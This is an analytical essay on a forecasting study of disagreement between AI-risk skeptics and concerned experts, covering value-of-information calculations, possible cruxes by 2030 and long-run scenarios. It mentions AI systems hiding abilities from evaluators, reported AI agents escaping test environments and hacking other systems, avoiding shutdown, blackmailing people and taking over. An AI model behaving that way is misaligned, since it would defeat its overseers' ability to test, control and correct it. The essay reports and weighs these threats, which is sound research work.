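The four groups had started with similar estimates, so the talk created the difference between them. Afterwards, the people who knew least were the most worried. In the AI Impacts survey, by contrast, researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave higher estimates than those who had thought little. The talk's effect fits ordinary Bayesian reasoning, in which a new argument moves people less if they have already heard it or taken many others into account. The drop in the experts' estimates means little, because they rated their own expertise and only two of them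 changed their answers.

Like the 2023 project, the study had no control group. Its audience was already far more worried than most people, as one might expect at a talk about a book with that title. The AI researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave a much lower median estimate, 5%, although their question did not ask them to assume that companies would go unimpeded. Forty people filled in only the first survey. If some of them left early because the talk annoyed them, the change among those who stayed overstates the talk's effect. Nobody surveyed the audience again a month later to see whether the change lasted.

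Kestin and Soares also found that people became more confident in their estimates, with the largest rise, 0.8 on a five-point scale, among newcomers. They take this as a sign that people were genuinely updating their beliefs. But an hour with a good speaker could also raise confidence through simple persuasion, and Soares, who made the case for danger, helped write up the results. A fairly simple experiment could distinguish the two explanations. An organiser could randomly assign half of an audience to hear Soares and the other half to hear a skeptic such as Arvind Narayanan, then have each half hear the other speaker. If the newcomers ended up believing whoever had spoken last, they would have learned little about AI risk from the talk. If both halves settled on similar estimates regardless of the order, there would be better reason to think the arguments had moved them.

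## Which events by 2030 would narrow the gap?

The 22 participants in the 2023 project mostly kept their forecasts after hearing each other's arguments. Because someone who resists an argument may still be able to name an event that would change their mind, the organisers also had them look for cruxes that would be settled by 2030.

### How the organisers chose the questions

The roughly 250 ideas came from the video calls, from forum threads on subjects such as robotics and policy, and from AI experts whom the institute was interviewing for another project. The organisers reworded the most promising ones so that outsiders could later check the answers. For example, a general worry about AI seeking power became a question about whether developers would try to disable or destroy an AI system that cost at least $10 million to develop after it had done any of seven listed things, such as hacking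 or taking control of a bank account.

Three of the four questions in the hour-long round were fuller versions of questions that participants also answered in ten minutes. The comparisons below leave out the fourth, about explosive economic growth by 2070, because this section covers only events by 2030.

For each question, participants gave the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 (the risk), the probability that the event would happen, and the risk if it did happen. The risk if it didn't happen follows from those three:

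risk if no = (risk now − chance of event × risk if yes) / (1 − chance of event)

Rosenberg and colleagues believe most participants answered by imagining the whole world in which the event had happened. Someone might therefore be more worried if the United States regulated AI because they think Congress would act only if AI had already done something alarming, not because they think regulation is dangerous.

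### How much one person expects to learn

The value of information (VOI) of a question is how much a person expects the answer to change their forecast. Rosenberg and colleagues measure the change with a log score, the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 20% chance scores log₁₀ 0.20, or −0.70, and one who gave it 28% scores −0.55, which is better.

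Suppose a forecaster moves from p to q after learning an answer. If q is the right probability, the expected improvement in their score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two forecasts:

D(q, p) = q × log₁₀(q / p) + (1 − q) × log₁₀((1 − q) / (1 − p))

The forecaster doesn't yet know the answer, so the VOI is the average of the two possible improvements, weighted by the chance c that the event happens:

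VOI = c × D(risk if yes, risk now) + (1 − c) × D(risk if no, risk now)

Suppose someone puts the risk from AI at 20% and the chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030 at 35%. If that event would raise their risk estimate to 28%, its absence should lower the estimate to 15.7%. The Kullback–Leibler divergences (base 10) of these two estimates from the original 20% are 0.00797 and 0.00267. Weighting each by its probability gives the value of information (VOI), which is 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267, or about 0.0045.

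That number means little without a comparison. The most informative question possible is whether the catastrophe will happen, and its VOI is the entropy of the original forecast:

H(p) = −p × log₁₀ p − (1 − p) × log₁₀(1 − p)

For someone whose forecast is 20%, the entropy is 0.217, so the question about copying and shutdown is worth 2.08% of the maximum, or about a fiftieth as much as knowing the outcome for certain. The question is a good one by the project's standards.

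The percentage is also a better measure than the raw divergence. Rosenberg and colleagues chose logarithms partly because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. But the divergence is only 0.0002 for the first move, against 0.0015 for the second. The results match their ranking only when divided by the entropy, which gives 4.9% for the first and 0.8% for the second.

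A question has no value to someone who would give the same forecast whatever the answer. One example in the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, a page with the project's data and code, is a skeptic called Eve (all the participants' names are aliases). She saw a 15% chance that AI would play a part in most of the costliest cyberattacks and that a cyberattack would kill or injure at least a hundred people. Her risk estimate was 3% whether or not this happened, so the question's value of information (VOI) was zero for her.

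A skeptic's low estimate of the risk limits both which tests they can agree to and how much they can expect to learn from any question. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't coherently give more than a 10% chance that their estimate will ever exceed 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Even a crystal ball that revealed the outcome would be worth only 0.0034 to this person, about a seventieth of its value to someone at 25%.

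### What each camp most wanted to know

Six questions had no value to the median member of either camp:

- whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year until 2030
- whether AI alone would write successful apps and published review articles
- whether the US government would require testing of AI systems before release
- whether Democrats and Republicans would differ sharply over the importance of AI
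- whether researchers would publish four examples of AI systems pursuing the sub-goals that the theory of instrumental convergence predicts
- whether 40% of a panel of biologists, anthropologists and other scientists would endorse that theory

A large disagreement is not always a crux. On the testing question, the median concerned participant put the probability at 80% and the median skeptic at 10%, but neither would have changed their risk estimate on learning the answer. On the growth question, many participants said that 4% was not very surprising by historical standards, or that they saw no clear link to AI risk.

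The two questions on instrumental convergence probably failed mainly because of their wording. Both camps thought the idea was important, and related questions about power-seeking did better. Commenting on the four published examples, one concerned participant said such behaviour was "not very difficult to demonstrate".

| Event by 2030 | Value to median skeptic | Value to median concerned participant |
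|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median estimate of extinction risk from AI reaches 5% | 1.15% | 0.43% |
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 0.90% | 1.35% |
| Superforecasters become 90% sure that a technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 0.45% | 0% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers say their risk estimate has halved | 0% | 2.43% |
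| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 0.00% | 2.04% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to AI alignment | 0.01% | 1.51% |

The figures are percentages of the maximum. The five alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems do what humans intend, are Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah.

For each camp, the most informative question was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The median skeptic would learn nothing if alignment researchers changed theirs. One skeptic, Gus, wrote, "They seem to think very differently to me," and saw no reason to follow them if their arguments hadn't already convinced him. The concerned participants were somewhat more open to the other side, but they would still learn much less from a change among superforecasters than from one among alignment researchers.

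Rosenberg and colleagues think participants are more likely to treat a change in their peers' views as a sign of surprising new evidence than to simply defer to them. That seems reasonable, but it makes these questions much less useful than their scores suggest. If a superforecaster would start to worry when others did, we still don't know what would worry the others. Even the question about lethal technology depends on what superforecasters believe.

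In the remaining top questions, the concerned participants mostly asked about alignment, including whether anyone would solve it and whether AI systems would turn out able to escape control. The skeptics asked whether AI would cause harm or gain the means to do so. One of their better questions was whether an AI would, on its own initiative, change the result of a democratic election. If that happened, the median skeptic's risk estimate would rise at least tenfold, but the skeptics gave it a chance of well under 1%.

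The organisers also looked at each person's single best question. The median value of these questions was 5.3% of the maximum for the concerned group and 9.5% for the skeptics. For a skeptic whose forecast was 1%, a question would reach about 9.5% if the event had a 20% chance of happening and would move the forecast to 3.4% if it happened and 0.4% if it didn't. Both medians are probably too high, because the largest of some thirty rough answers is likely to be an overestimate.

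### Would an answer bring two people closer?

A question can teach both sides a lot without bringing them together. The value of discrimination (VOD) therefore measures how much the gap between two people should shrink once they know the answer. Rosenberg and colleagues define the gap between forecasts a and b as the divergence in both directions:

gap = D(a, b) + D(b, a)

This equals the difference between the two probabilities multiplied by the difference between their log-odds, in base 10. The VOD is then

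VOD = gap now − [c × gap if yes + (1 − c) × gap if no]

where c is the geometric mean of the odds that the two people give the event, converted back to a probability. If the VOD is positive, the question is a convergent crux. If it is negative, the question is a divergent crux, and the two people should expect to disagree more after the answer than before. For Alice and Bob, who disagreed only about whether an economic boom would come, the VOD of that question is 99% of its maximum.

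Nothing the participants found came close to that. The best convergent crux was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar testing organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can plan their own replication, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down outside a controlled environment. The institute illustrates its effect with Blake, a skeptic, and Yael, a concerned participant. Their result was the median among all 121 pairs of opponents. Blake gave such a finding a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%, which combine to 22.2%.

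| | Blake's risk estimate | Yael's risk estimate | Gap in percentage points | Gap as defined above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 0.493 |
| Evaluators find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 0.696 |
| They don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.401 |
| Expected after the answer | | | 21.7 | 0.466 |

The gap in the last column should shrink by 0.026, which is about 5.3% of 0.493. Rosenberg and colleagues give 5.35%, which differs only by rounding. They also describe this as a fall from 22.7 to 21.48 percentage points, which doesn't follow. A weighted average of the gaps in points is 21.7, a fall of about one point, or 4.5%. The published 21.48 seems to come from applying the 5.35% to a gap measured on a different scale. The mistake is small, and on either measure the best question they found would leave about 95% of the disagreement.

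### Where the narrowing comes from

The table also shows that the gap between Blake and Yael would narrow only if the evaluators found nothing and Yael became less worried. If the evaluators found the abilities, both would worry more, but Yael's concern would rise much further, widening the gap.

Yael can't expect the gap to narrow on average. Her current forecast already allows for both answers, so by her own probabilities the expected gap is still 22.7 points. Blake thinks a finding is less likely and so expects Yael's forecast to fall by about 1.8 points. The one-point narrowing is a compromise between these two expectations. A convergent crux of this kind is a disagreement about what will happen, and the outcome will surprise at least one person.

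This explains why some pairs did much better. Flint, a skeptic, gave the finding a 1% chance, and Riley, a concerned participant, gave it 55%. For them the question had a VOD of 23% of the maximum. The same reasoning suggests a rough rule for pairs in which the skeptic's own forecast hardly moves. When the skeptic thinks an event is less likely than the concerned person does, the question should narrow the gap if the event would alarm the concerned person and widen it if the event would reassure them.

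| Event by 2030 | Chance (concerned / skeptic) | Concerned group's risk if yes / if no | Skeptics' risk if yes / if no | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find the three abilities | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% | 5.4% narrower |
| Two major powers at war | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 18.9% | 0.2% / 0.12% | 2.1% narrower |
| AI becomes 100 times more efficient within a month | 15% / 2% | 32% / 23.1% | 0.3% / 0.1% | 1.4% narrower |
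| AI solves a famous mathematical problem | 10% / 20% | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.1% | 1.6% wider |
| Experts agree on a solution to alignment | 5% / 5% | 2% / 23.8% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 2.0% wider |
| The US adopts four of twelve proposed AI policies | 65% / 15% | 20% / 22.9% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 7.1% wider |
| Three of five alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 10.3% wider |

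Every figure is a median, and medians in the same row can come from different people, so the rows don't always add up. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy proposed the twelve policies in April 2023.

A positive finding by the evaluators would narrow the gap more in log-odds than in percentage points. If the median skeptic rose to 1% while the median concerned participant stayed at 25%, the ratio between their odds would fall from 333 to 33. That would close about 40% of the gap in log-odds but hardly any of it in percentage points. Answers to the ten-minute version of the question suggest a smaller shift, with the median skeptic rising only to 0.25%.

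The strongest divergent crux was whether the alignment researchers would halve their estimates. In the median pair, Riley was at 30% and Claire, a skeptic, at one in a billion. Riley saw a 20% chance that the researchers would do so, and would drop to 15% if they did and rise to 33.8% if they didn't. Claire thought it only 1% likely and would not have moved either way. The combined chance is about 5%, so the probable result is that Riley becomes more worried and Claire stays put. (Claire's forecast was probably the typing error for one in a million, but correcting it changes the result only from 10.3% to 10.8%.)

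### How firm the rankings are

With eleven people in each camp, one unusual participant can change how the questions rank. To test this, the organisers drew many random samples from the participants, with repetition, and re-ranked the questions in each. The concerned group's leading questions stayed near the top. Among the skeptics, the question about superforecasters ranked above each of the others in about three-quarters of the samples, but much of the order below it was noise.

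Some answers were also inconsistent. For example, someone who puts the risk at 1% and gives an event a 10% chance can't say the risk would be 50% if the event happened, because that would make the overall risk at least 5%. The organisers asked people to revise such answers and dropped the six sets that were still inconsistent. They dropped seven more that implied a risk of exactly 0% or 100% if the event didn't happen. Thirteen out of 647 is few for such an unfamiliar task, but four of the thirteen were about the skeptics' top-ranked question, whether superforecasters would change their minds. If all four came from skeptics, that question's first place depends on the answers of at most seven people.

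More worryingly, one event raised concerned participants' median estimate of existential risk when they had ten minutes to think, but lowered it when they had an hour. The event was AI causing two disasters by 2030, the first killing at least 10,000 people or doing $1 billion of damage, and the second, within three years, at least ten times as bad. In the ten-minute round, the median estimate was 37% if this happened and 23% if it didn't. In the hour-long round, it was 17% if it happened and still 23% if it didn't, plausibly because people with more time considered how governments would react to the first disaster. But even in the hour-long round, one concerned participant said 90% and another 6%, so the median describes hardly anyone's view.

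The same split appeared on the evaluators' question. Five concerned participants would have raised their estimates by 5 to 20 points after a positive finding, but another, Ume, would have dropped from 60% to 3%. Ume thought an AI system clever enough to have these abilities would show them to its testers only if it was on their side or too foolish to hide them. Some skeptics doubted the testers. Eve saw "powerful incentives for safety organizations" to conclude that a model had technically qualified.

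We also don't know how much several events together would narrow the gap. The organisers asked about one event at a time, so the figure of about 5% is the effect of the best single question, not of everything people will learn by 2030. The effects can't simply be added up. The events are surely related, since AI is more likely to do serious damage in a world where evaluators find these abilities.

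### Better questions from interviews

The institute's interviews with AI experts were part of a more systematic search for informative questions. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes hour-long interviews with 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as the population falling below 5,000. They then named events, usually for three dates before 2100, that they thought at least 10% likely and that would change their estimate. The result is a small tree in which each branch shows how the estimated risk changes if an event happens. Participants competed for a $1,000 prize for the most valuable questions.

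The researchers turned the trees into 75 forecasting questions, and eight superforecasters gave the probabilities needed to calculate each question's value of information. The researchers then compared 13 of the questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025).

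| Question | Average share of maximum VOI |
|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual, by 2050 | 6.3% |
| AI systems deprive many people of money, votes, movement or other basics, by 2030 | 3.6% |
| Revenue from deep learning, by 2030 | 1.7% |
| Developers have to shut down a power-seeking AI, by 2050 | 1.6% |
| Best of the popular website questions: success in aligning superintelligent AI | 0.3% |

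A question's popularity is a poor guide to how much it reveals about extinction. Nearly half of the websites' AI questions concerned the speed of progress, and only 7% concerned actual harm, compared with 20% of the interview questions. The comparison is a little unfair to the websites, because people there choose questions that interest them, and nobody selected those questions for what they reveal about extinction.

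These scores are averages of eight people's answers, some of which were snap judgments, so one person could have raised a score a great deal. They also can't be compared directly with the medians from the adversarial collaboration. But McCaslin and colleagues found a similar difference. Experts and superforecasters both valued questions about concrete harm, while experts were more likely to value questions about alignment. The experts were also much more worried on the whole, so either their expertise or their worry could explain the difference.

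McCaslin and colleagues put ten of the best questions online in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), where they are open to the public. Two of the Manifold markets described earlier, on deep-learning revenue and on a shutdown for power-seeking, cover the same topics, but with two traders they are very weak evidence.

### Where the questions stand in late 2026

One of the 33 quick questions already seems to have an answer, more than three years before the deadline. The organisers asked whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem from David Hilbert's 1900 list, or an unsolved Millennium Prize problem. In November 2026 AI produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both lists. In October OpenAI had released an AI proof of half of another Millennium problem, on quantum Yang–Mills theory. Dan Kagan-Kans reports in *I spoke to seven physics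 experts grappling with the AI revolution* (November 2026) that a committee of outside experts accepted that proof. Under the 2023 rules a panel of researchers at Open Philanthropy would have to confirm the answer to the question, but they seem unlikely to reject it.

The participants expected this to change their forecasts very little. The question had no value for the median skeptic and 0.3% of the maximum value for the median concerned participant. If anything, concerned participants expected a yes to make them slightly less worried. The participants may have been right that skill at mathematics is weak evidence of danger, but they had ten minutes to imagine the event, and people are not very good at predicting their own reactions. In 2023 the concerned group often expected specific AI policies to make little difference to their forecasts, and then several members lowered them within weeks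 because politicians had started to pay attention. The institute could easily test the participants' predictions by asking the same 22 people for a new forecast now.

The evaluators' question is harder to judge. Testing bodies now report abilities that would have been remarkable in 2023. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help, though the network had no defenders. Reuters reported that month that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

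None of this amounts to a finding that a model can replicate, gather resources and resist shutdown in realistic conditions, and breaking into networks is at most part of what that would take. But it makes the median skeptic's 1% estimate look low. Years of progress without such a finding would have narrowed the gap between Blake and Yael, and that outcome is now less likely than it seemed in 2023. The disclosed escapes may bear more directly on the question about developers shutting down a power-seeking AI, since an AI hacking on its own initiative was one of the seven listed behaviours. The answer would then depend on whether stopping an agent counts as trying to disable the system.

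The answer to the question about the five researchers appears to be no. Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI systems on human feedback, spoke at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *'Sock puppets'* (Forbes Australia, November 2026) quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". A takeover need not be an existential catastrophe under the 2023 definition, and he gave no probability there to compare with an earlier one. Still, the remark suggests that his estimate has not halved.

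Soares, another of the five, told a Harvard audience in March that building superhuman AI would probably be fatal. Unless one of them changes position by 2030, Nanda, Ngo and Shah would all have to report that their estimates had halved. If they don't, Riley has already said the estimate would rise from 30% to 33.8%. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question said it would make no difference to them.

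## What differences would remain whatever happens by 2030?

Answering the best short-term question that the two camps found in 2023 would have left about 95% of their disagreement in place. One reason is that they expect the danger at different times. The camps came far closer to agreeing when the organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over a much longer period.

### The next thousand years

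Rosenberg and colleagues counted six outcomes as severe harm. Three were extinction, caused deliberately by people using AI, deliberately by an AI, or accidentally by an AI. In the fourth, AI cuts the population to less than half its 2023 level. In the other two, most people survive but live badly, because people misuse AI or because AI does damage nobody intended. Living badly meant that the median country would score below 4 out of 10 when people rated their own lives. In 2020–2022, the median country was Bolivia, at about 5.7.

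| When severe harm from AI first happens | Median concerned participant | Median skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

The last row implies a 40% chance of severe harm for the concerned camp and 30% for the skeptics. The skeptics' medians for the three periods add up to almost 40%, so the agreement may be even closer. (Medians of separate answers need not add up to 100%.)

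The skeptics are more worried than the concerned camp about the period after 2100. If the world reaches 2100 without severe harm, a rough calculation from these medians puts the chance of it happening later at about 6% for the concerned camp and 35% for the skeptics. The concerned camp presumably thinks that a civilisation that survives the arrival of superhuman AI will have learned to control it. Wesley, a concerned participant, expected things to be fine if researchers solved the technical problems of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors and preventing them from faking good behaviour.

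The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on the question.

| Question | Concerned | Skeptics | Gap in points | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 (final forecasts) | 20% | 0.12% | 19.9 | 208 |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 32% | 1% | 31 | 47 |
| Any of the six harms by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 27.4 | 6.5 |
| Any of the six harms within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 10 | 1.6 |

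The agreement in the last row means less than it seems to, because the camps have different disasters in mind and nobody has shown any skill at forecasting the year 3000. Before 2100, the skeptics' medians for the three kinds of extinction add up to less than 0.1%, while those for the two kinds of misery add up to 6.5%. For the concerned camp, extinction accounts for about two-thirds of the total. The survey did not break down the later centuries in this way, so we can't tell whether the skeptics expect extinction or misery by 2500.

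The concerned camp also thought a very good future was more likely. Its median member gave a 38% chance that people would deploy powerful AI by 2100 and that life in the median country would then rate above 8 out of 10, compared with 13.5% for the median skeptic. The skeptics put more weight on middling futures, including a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, because of cost or a collective decision. The concerned camp put that chance at 4%.

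The organisers also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics, although the skeptics were 90% sure of powerful AI by 2100. Three of the eleven skeptics answered "never". Besides the obstacles they had already raised, such as the need for physical abilities, some skeptics expected AI to run out of useful training data. Two said they would change their view of AI progress if systems could learn from sensory data as people do. Others expected people and AI to merge gradually, so that the question would have no clear answer.

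### Extinction or loss of control

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, objected to the 2023 project's focus on extinction. He thought extremely bad outcomes were about five times as likely as extinction, and estimated that the project's definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expected from AI. In one of his scenarios, AI systems seize power and kill billions of people, but leave the rest alive with a tiny share of the world's resources while an economy run by machines grows rapidly. This would not count as a catastrophe under the project's definition.

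Josh Rosenberg answered in *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies* that the team had wanted a broader definition but could not find a satisfying way to judge whether humanity had lost its long-term potential. Their concerned advisers had thought extinction and collapse would cover enough.

Greenblatt later guessed, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, that if misaligned AI systems took over, about half of all people would die on average, with a 25% chance of extinction. His main reason for hope is that keeping people alive would probably take less than a billionth of the resources such systems could eventually reach, so even a slight preference for human survival might be enough. A reader replied that the chance of AI caring even slightly was no more than 10–15%. Even if both thought a takeover 40% likely, Greenblatt would put extinction at 10% and the reader would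 put it far higher.

It is unclear how the skeptics of 2023 would have answered a question about takeover. The question about displacement is the nearest substitute, but Greenblatt pointed out that it also covers cases where people choose to rely on AI advisers that serve them well. Still, the skeptics' median date for displacement was 2450, so they probably didn't think a hostile takeover by 2100 was likely. A better definition would therefore change the size of the gap but not close it.

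### Four disagreements that multiply

Rosenberg and colleagues trace the dispute to four questions: how soon AI will far surpass people in every relevant area, how often AI systems will develop goals that lead to extinction, whether killing everyone will remain hard, and how well society will respond. Moderate disagreement on all four is enough to produce the whole gap, as this invented example shows.

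| By 2100 | Concerned | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| AI far surpasses people in every relevant area | 80% | 20% |
| If so, it has goals that lead to extinction | 60% | 15% |
| If so, it is able to kill everyone | 70% | 20% |
| If so, society fails to stop it | 60% | 20% |
| All four | 20% | 0.12% |

Only the 15% comes from a participant, the skeptic Gus, who gave it as the chance that a superintelligent AI would seek human extinction. The skeptic's and the concerned person's answers to any one question differ by at most a factor of four, but the products of their answers differ by a factor of 168. If the skeptic adopted the concerned person's answer to any one question, the skeptic's result would rise to at most 0.48%. That would help explain why no single crux was worth much.

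**Speed.** The skeptics' best argument is that new technologies nearly always take longer to invent, build and adopt than their enthusiasts expect. James, a skeptic, said his view of the risk would be substantially different for the 22nd century or later. The concerned camp replied that human-level AI would speed up AI research itself, and that it could bribe or blackmail people into acting for it, so it would not need the robots some skeptics thought essential.

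The two camps' forecasts of explosive economic growth show how far apart they are on speed. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in any one year by 2070, while the median skeptic gave 2%. Every skeptic gave a lower probability than every concerned participant. The concerned group also expected to learn more from this question than from any that would resolve by 2030.

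But the participants disagreed about what such growth would mean. Ten would become more worried if it happened, eight would become less worried, and four would not change their forecast. Vincent, a concerned participant, would forecast 60% if it happened and 14% if it didn't, because he thought AI able to transform the economy would have much in common with AI able to end the world. Stella, in the same camp, would drop to 1% if it happened and rise to 20% if it didn't. She had noticed that the question excluded output from AI outside human control, so a boom would be evidence that people had learned to control very powerful systems.

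**Goals.** The skeptic Blake compared humanity to cockroaches. People kill the ones in their kitchens, but nobody has tried to hunt down every cockroach on Earth, and Blake saw no reason why a superior intelligence would do that to humans. The concerned camp answers that extinction doesn't require hostility. Humans have wiped out many species by using their habitat for something else, and an AI with almost any large goal would have a use for the land, energy and materials that people depend on.

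Some skeptics thought that AI trained on human writing would absorb human values. Stella replied that a system can imitate people without thinking like them, much as a person can predict an animal's behaviour without simulating its mind. Such a system might behave very differently in situations unlike its training. This is a good reply to the claim that human data guarantees human values, but it doesn't show that dangerous goals are likely.

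Skeptics and concerned participants disagree about how hard it would be to kill everyone. One skeptic pointed to Iqaluit, a Canadian Arctic town of nearly 10,000 people that outsiders can reach only by air or sea. Another calculated that more than seven million people in Papua New Guinea live off the land in rural areas, which is seven times the number of survivors that would rule out a catastrophe under the 2023 definition. These are strong arguments against a sudden massacre that reaches everyone, but they are weaker against a slower process. Pascal, a concerned participant, imagined an AI winning public support over several years for a reorganisation of the world that left few people out of reach. The difficulty of killing the last survivors can't be the main source of the dispute, because the gap between the two groups stayed wide when the question required only 60% of humanity to die.

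James compared society to an immune system, which reacts to harm and gets better at preventing it. An AI disaster alone would not raise his forecast, because he expected people to respond to it. The concerned camp answered that regulation usually arrives years after the first problems, and that each company has reason to accept a small chance of causing a catastrophe for a large chance of getting rich. The analogy also holds only if society survives the first disaster, which the concerned camp doubts.

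James noticed that his low forecast of AI risk depended partly on researchers' high ones. He expected them to make AI safe partly because so many of them were alarmed, so he would have less reason for confidence if they all became less worried.

### Theory against precedent

Both camps accept that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagree about which claim is extraordinary. Skeptics think it is the claim that humanity, after surviving for hundreds of thousands of years, will die out within a lifetime, while the concerned camp thinks it is the claim that people will go on living safely beside something much smarter than themselves.

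A recorded call between Blake and Wesley shows how hard such differences are to resolve. Blake, whose forecast was about one in a thousand, agreed that current safeguards looked inadequate and did not know whether anyone would invent better ones in time. Wesley could not see how such a low number followed. The moderator suggested that Blake gave most of the probability to futures that nobody had thought of. "Why does the complexity save you?" Wesley asked. He wanted to know why people should end up fine in 99% of those futures. Blake thought the moderator's description might be fair but had not answered Wesley's question when the call ran out of time.

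Both the skeptics and the concerned camp use precedent and theory, so the gap between them can't be explained by one side relying on precedent and the other on theory. The concerned camp's comparison with large mammals is a precedent, and the skeptics' argument that extinction would require many steps is theoretical.

Precedent alone doesn't produce the skeptics' answer either. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, tried to estimate the danger only from comparable past events, and found that the expected degree of AI control over the world was far greater than the chance of human extinction. Freitas Groff calls this a rough exercise that required many subjective choices. Such choices are a problem for the method, because someone has to decide whether superhuman AI is more like a new machine or a new species, and that decision largely determines the estimate.

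The contrast between theory and precedent mostly restates the gap. Its one useful prediction is that skeptics will respond more to demonstrated abilities than to arguments, and their answers fit it. But even a positive finding by the evaluators would have left the median skeptic's risk estimate far below the concerned camp's, so something else must account for the rest. To show that a general habit of mind is responsible, researchers would need to find the same people dividing in the same way over subjects unrelated to AI. Rosenberg and colleagues propose this as future work.

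The two groups may also differ in personality. The skeptics spent longer on each question, met more deadlines and answered more emails, which suggests that they were more conscientious. Some early readers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences. The evidence for either difference is slight. The organisers chose the skeptics partly because their work in the earlier tournament stood out, so their diligence may reflect how they were selected and be unrelated to their skepticism. Social ties are a more plausible influence, because each camp expected to learn most from its own peers, but people also choose peers who already reason as they do.

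### What opponents have signed together

Two rival accounts of the future of AI appeared in April 2025. In the scenario *AI 2027*, AI systems take over AI research and rapidly become superintelligent. Narayanan and Kapoor, the critics of probability estimates, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI would change the world gradually, as electricity did. That July, members of both teams looked for strong disagreements about the near future at a two-day workshop hosted by CSET, the Georgetown think tank, and were surprised to find none.

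The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini then drafted a joint statement, which both sides rewrote until they accepted it. The statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), lists eleven points of agreement. Several concern "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. Both teams think AI will behave like a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that if someone develops and deploys it within the next decade, the result will not be normal at all.

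The second point is a concession by Narayanan and Kapoor, who accept that strong AGI within a decade would mean their view had failed or stopped being useful. The dispute also differs from the one in 2023, when the camps agreed that powerful AI was coming and disagreed about what it would do. Here the two teams roughly agree that strong AGI would transform the world, but disagree about whether it is coming soon. The definitions account for part of the difference, since an AI that outperforms people at 95% of cognitive work could still fall well short of strong AGI.

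Both teams thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the *AI 2027* team agreed "only barely". Among its members, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date was 2030, Eli Lifland's was 2035 and Thomas Larsen's was 2033. Both teams also thought AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 but still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029.

On policy, they agreed that:

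- nobody has solved alignment, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned
- current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres
- developers should be open about their safety measures, with independent audits and stronger protection for whistleblowers
- governments need the expertise to follow what AI companies are doing
- a secret, rapid improvement in AI abilities would be dangerous, and governments should watch for one

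The two teams left open whether AI that automates AI research would set off an explosion of progress or run into a shortage of real-world data. Narayanan and Kapoor expect other safety controls to work even if alignment fails, while the *AI 2027* team thinks those controls will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. The statement gives no probability of catastrophe, so it doesn't show how far apart the teams are on how likely catastrophe is, the question that divided the camps of 2023.

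Some of the shared ground may not last. The text that Asterisk published also predicts that in early 2029 AI will still be unable to discover new science independently, a claim that is hard to maintain after the mathematical proofs of autumn 2026. The *AI 2027* team's forecasts have changed too. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 for AI so good at programming that a leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than give it up.

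Because the teams expected similar things in the next few years, they promised to develop measurements that would show which future was arriving. One effort in that direction is CRUX, which Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*. It gives AI long, messy real-world tasks and studies a few attempts closely. None of the paper's 18 authors wrote *AI 2027*, so CRUX can't be assumed to be a test that both sides designed.

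Choosing a shared test may be the hardest part. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe an exchange with Scott Alexander, another author of *AI 2027*, who saw self-improving AI as a central crux. They had barely mentioned it because they think the main limits on AI lie outside the technology, so better design cannot remove them. They doubt there is a coherent middle position between the two views, and expect that if they are wrong, they will be wrong "wholesale". If there is no such position, averaging the two forecasts would give a future that neither side considers likely.

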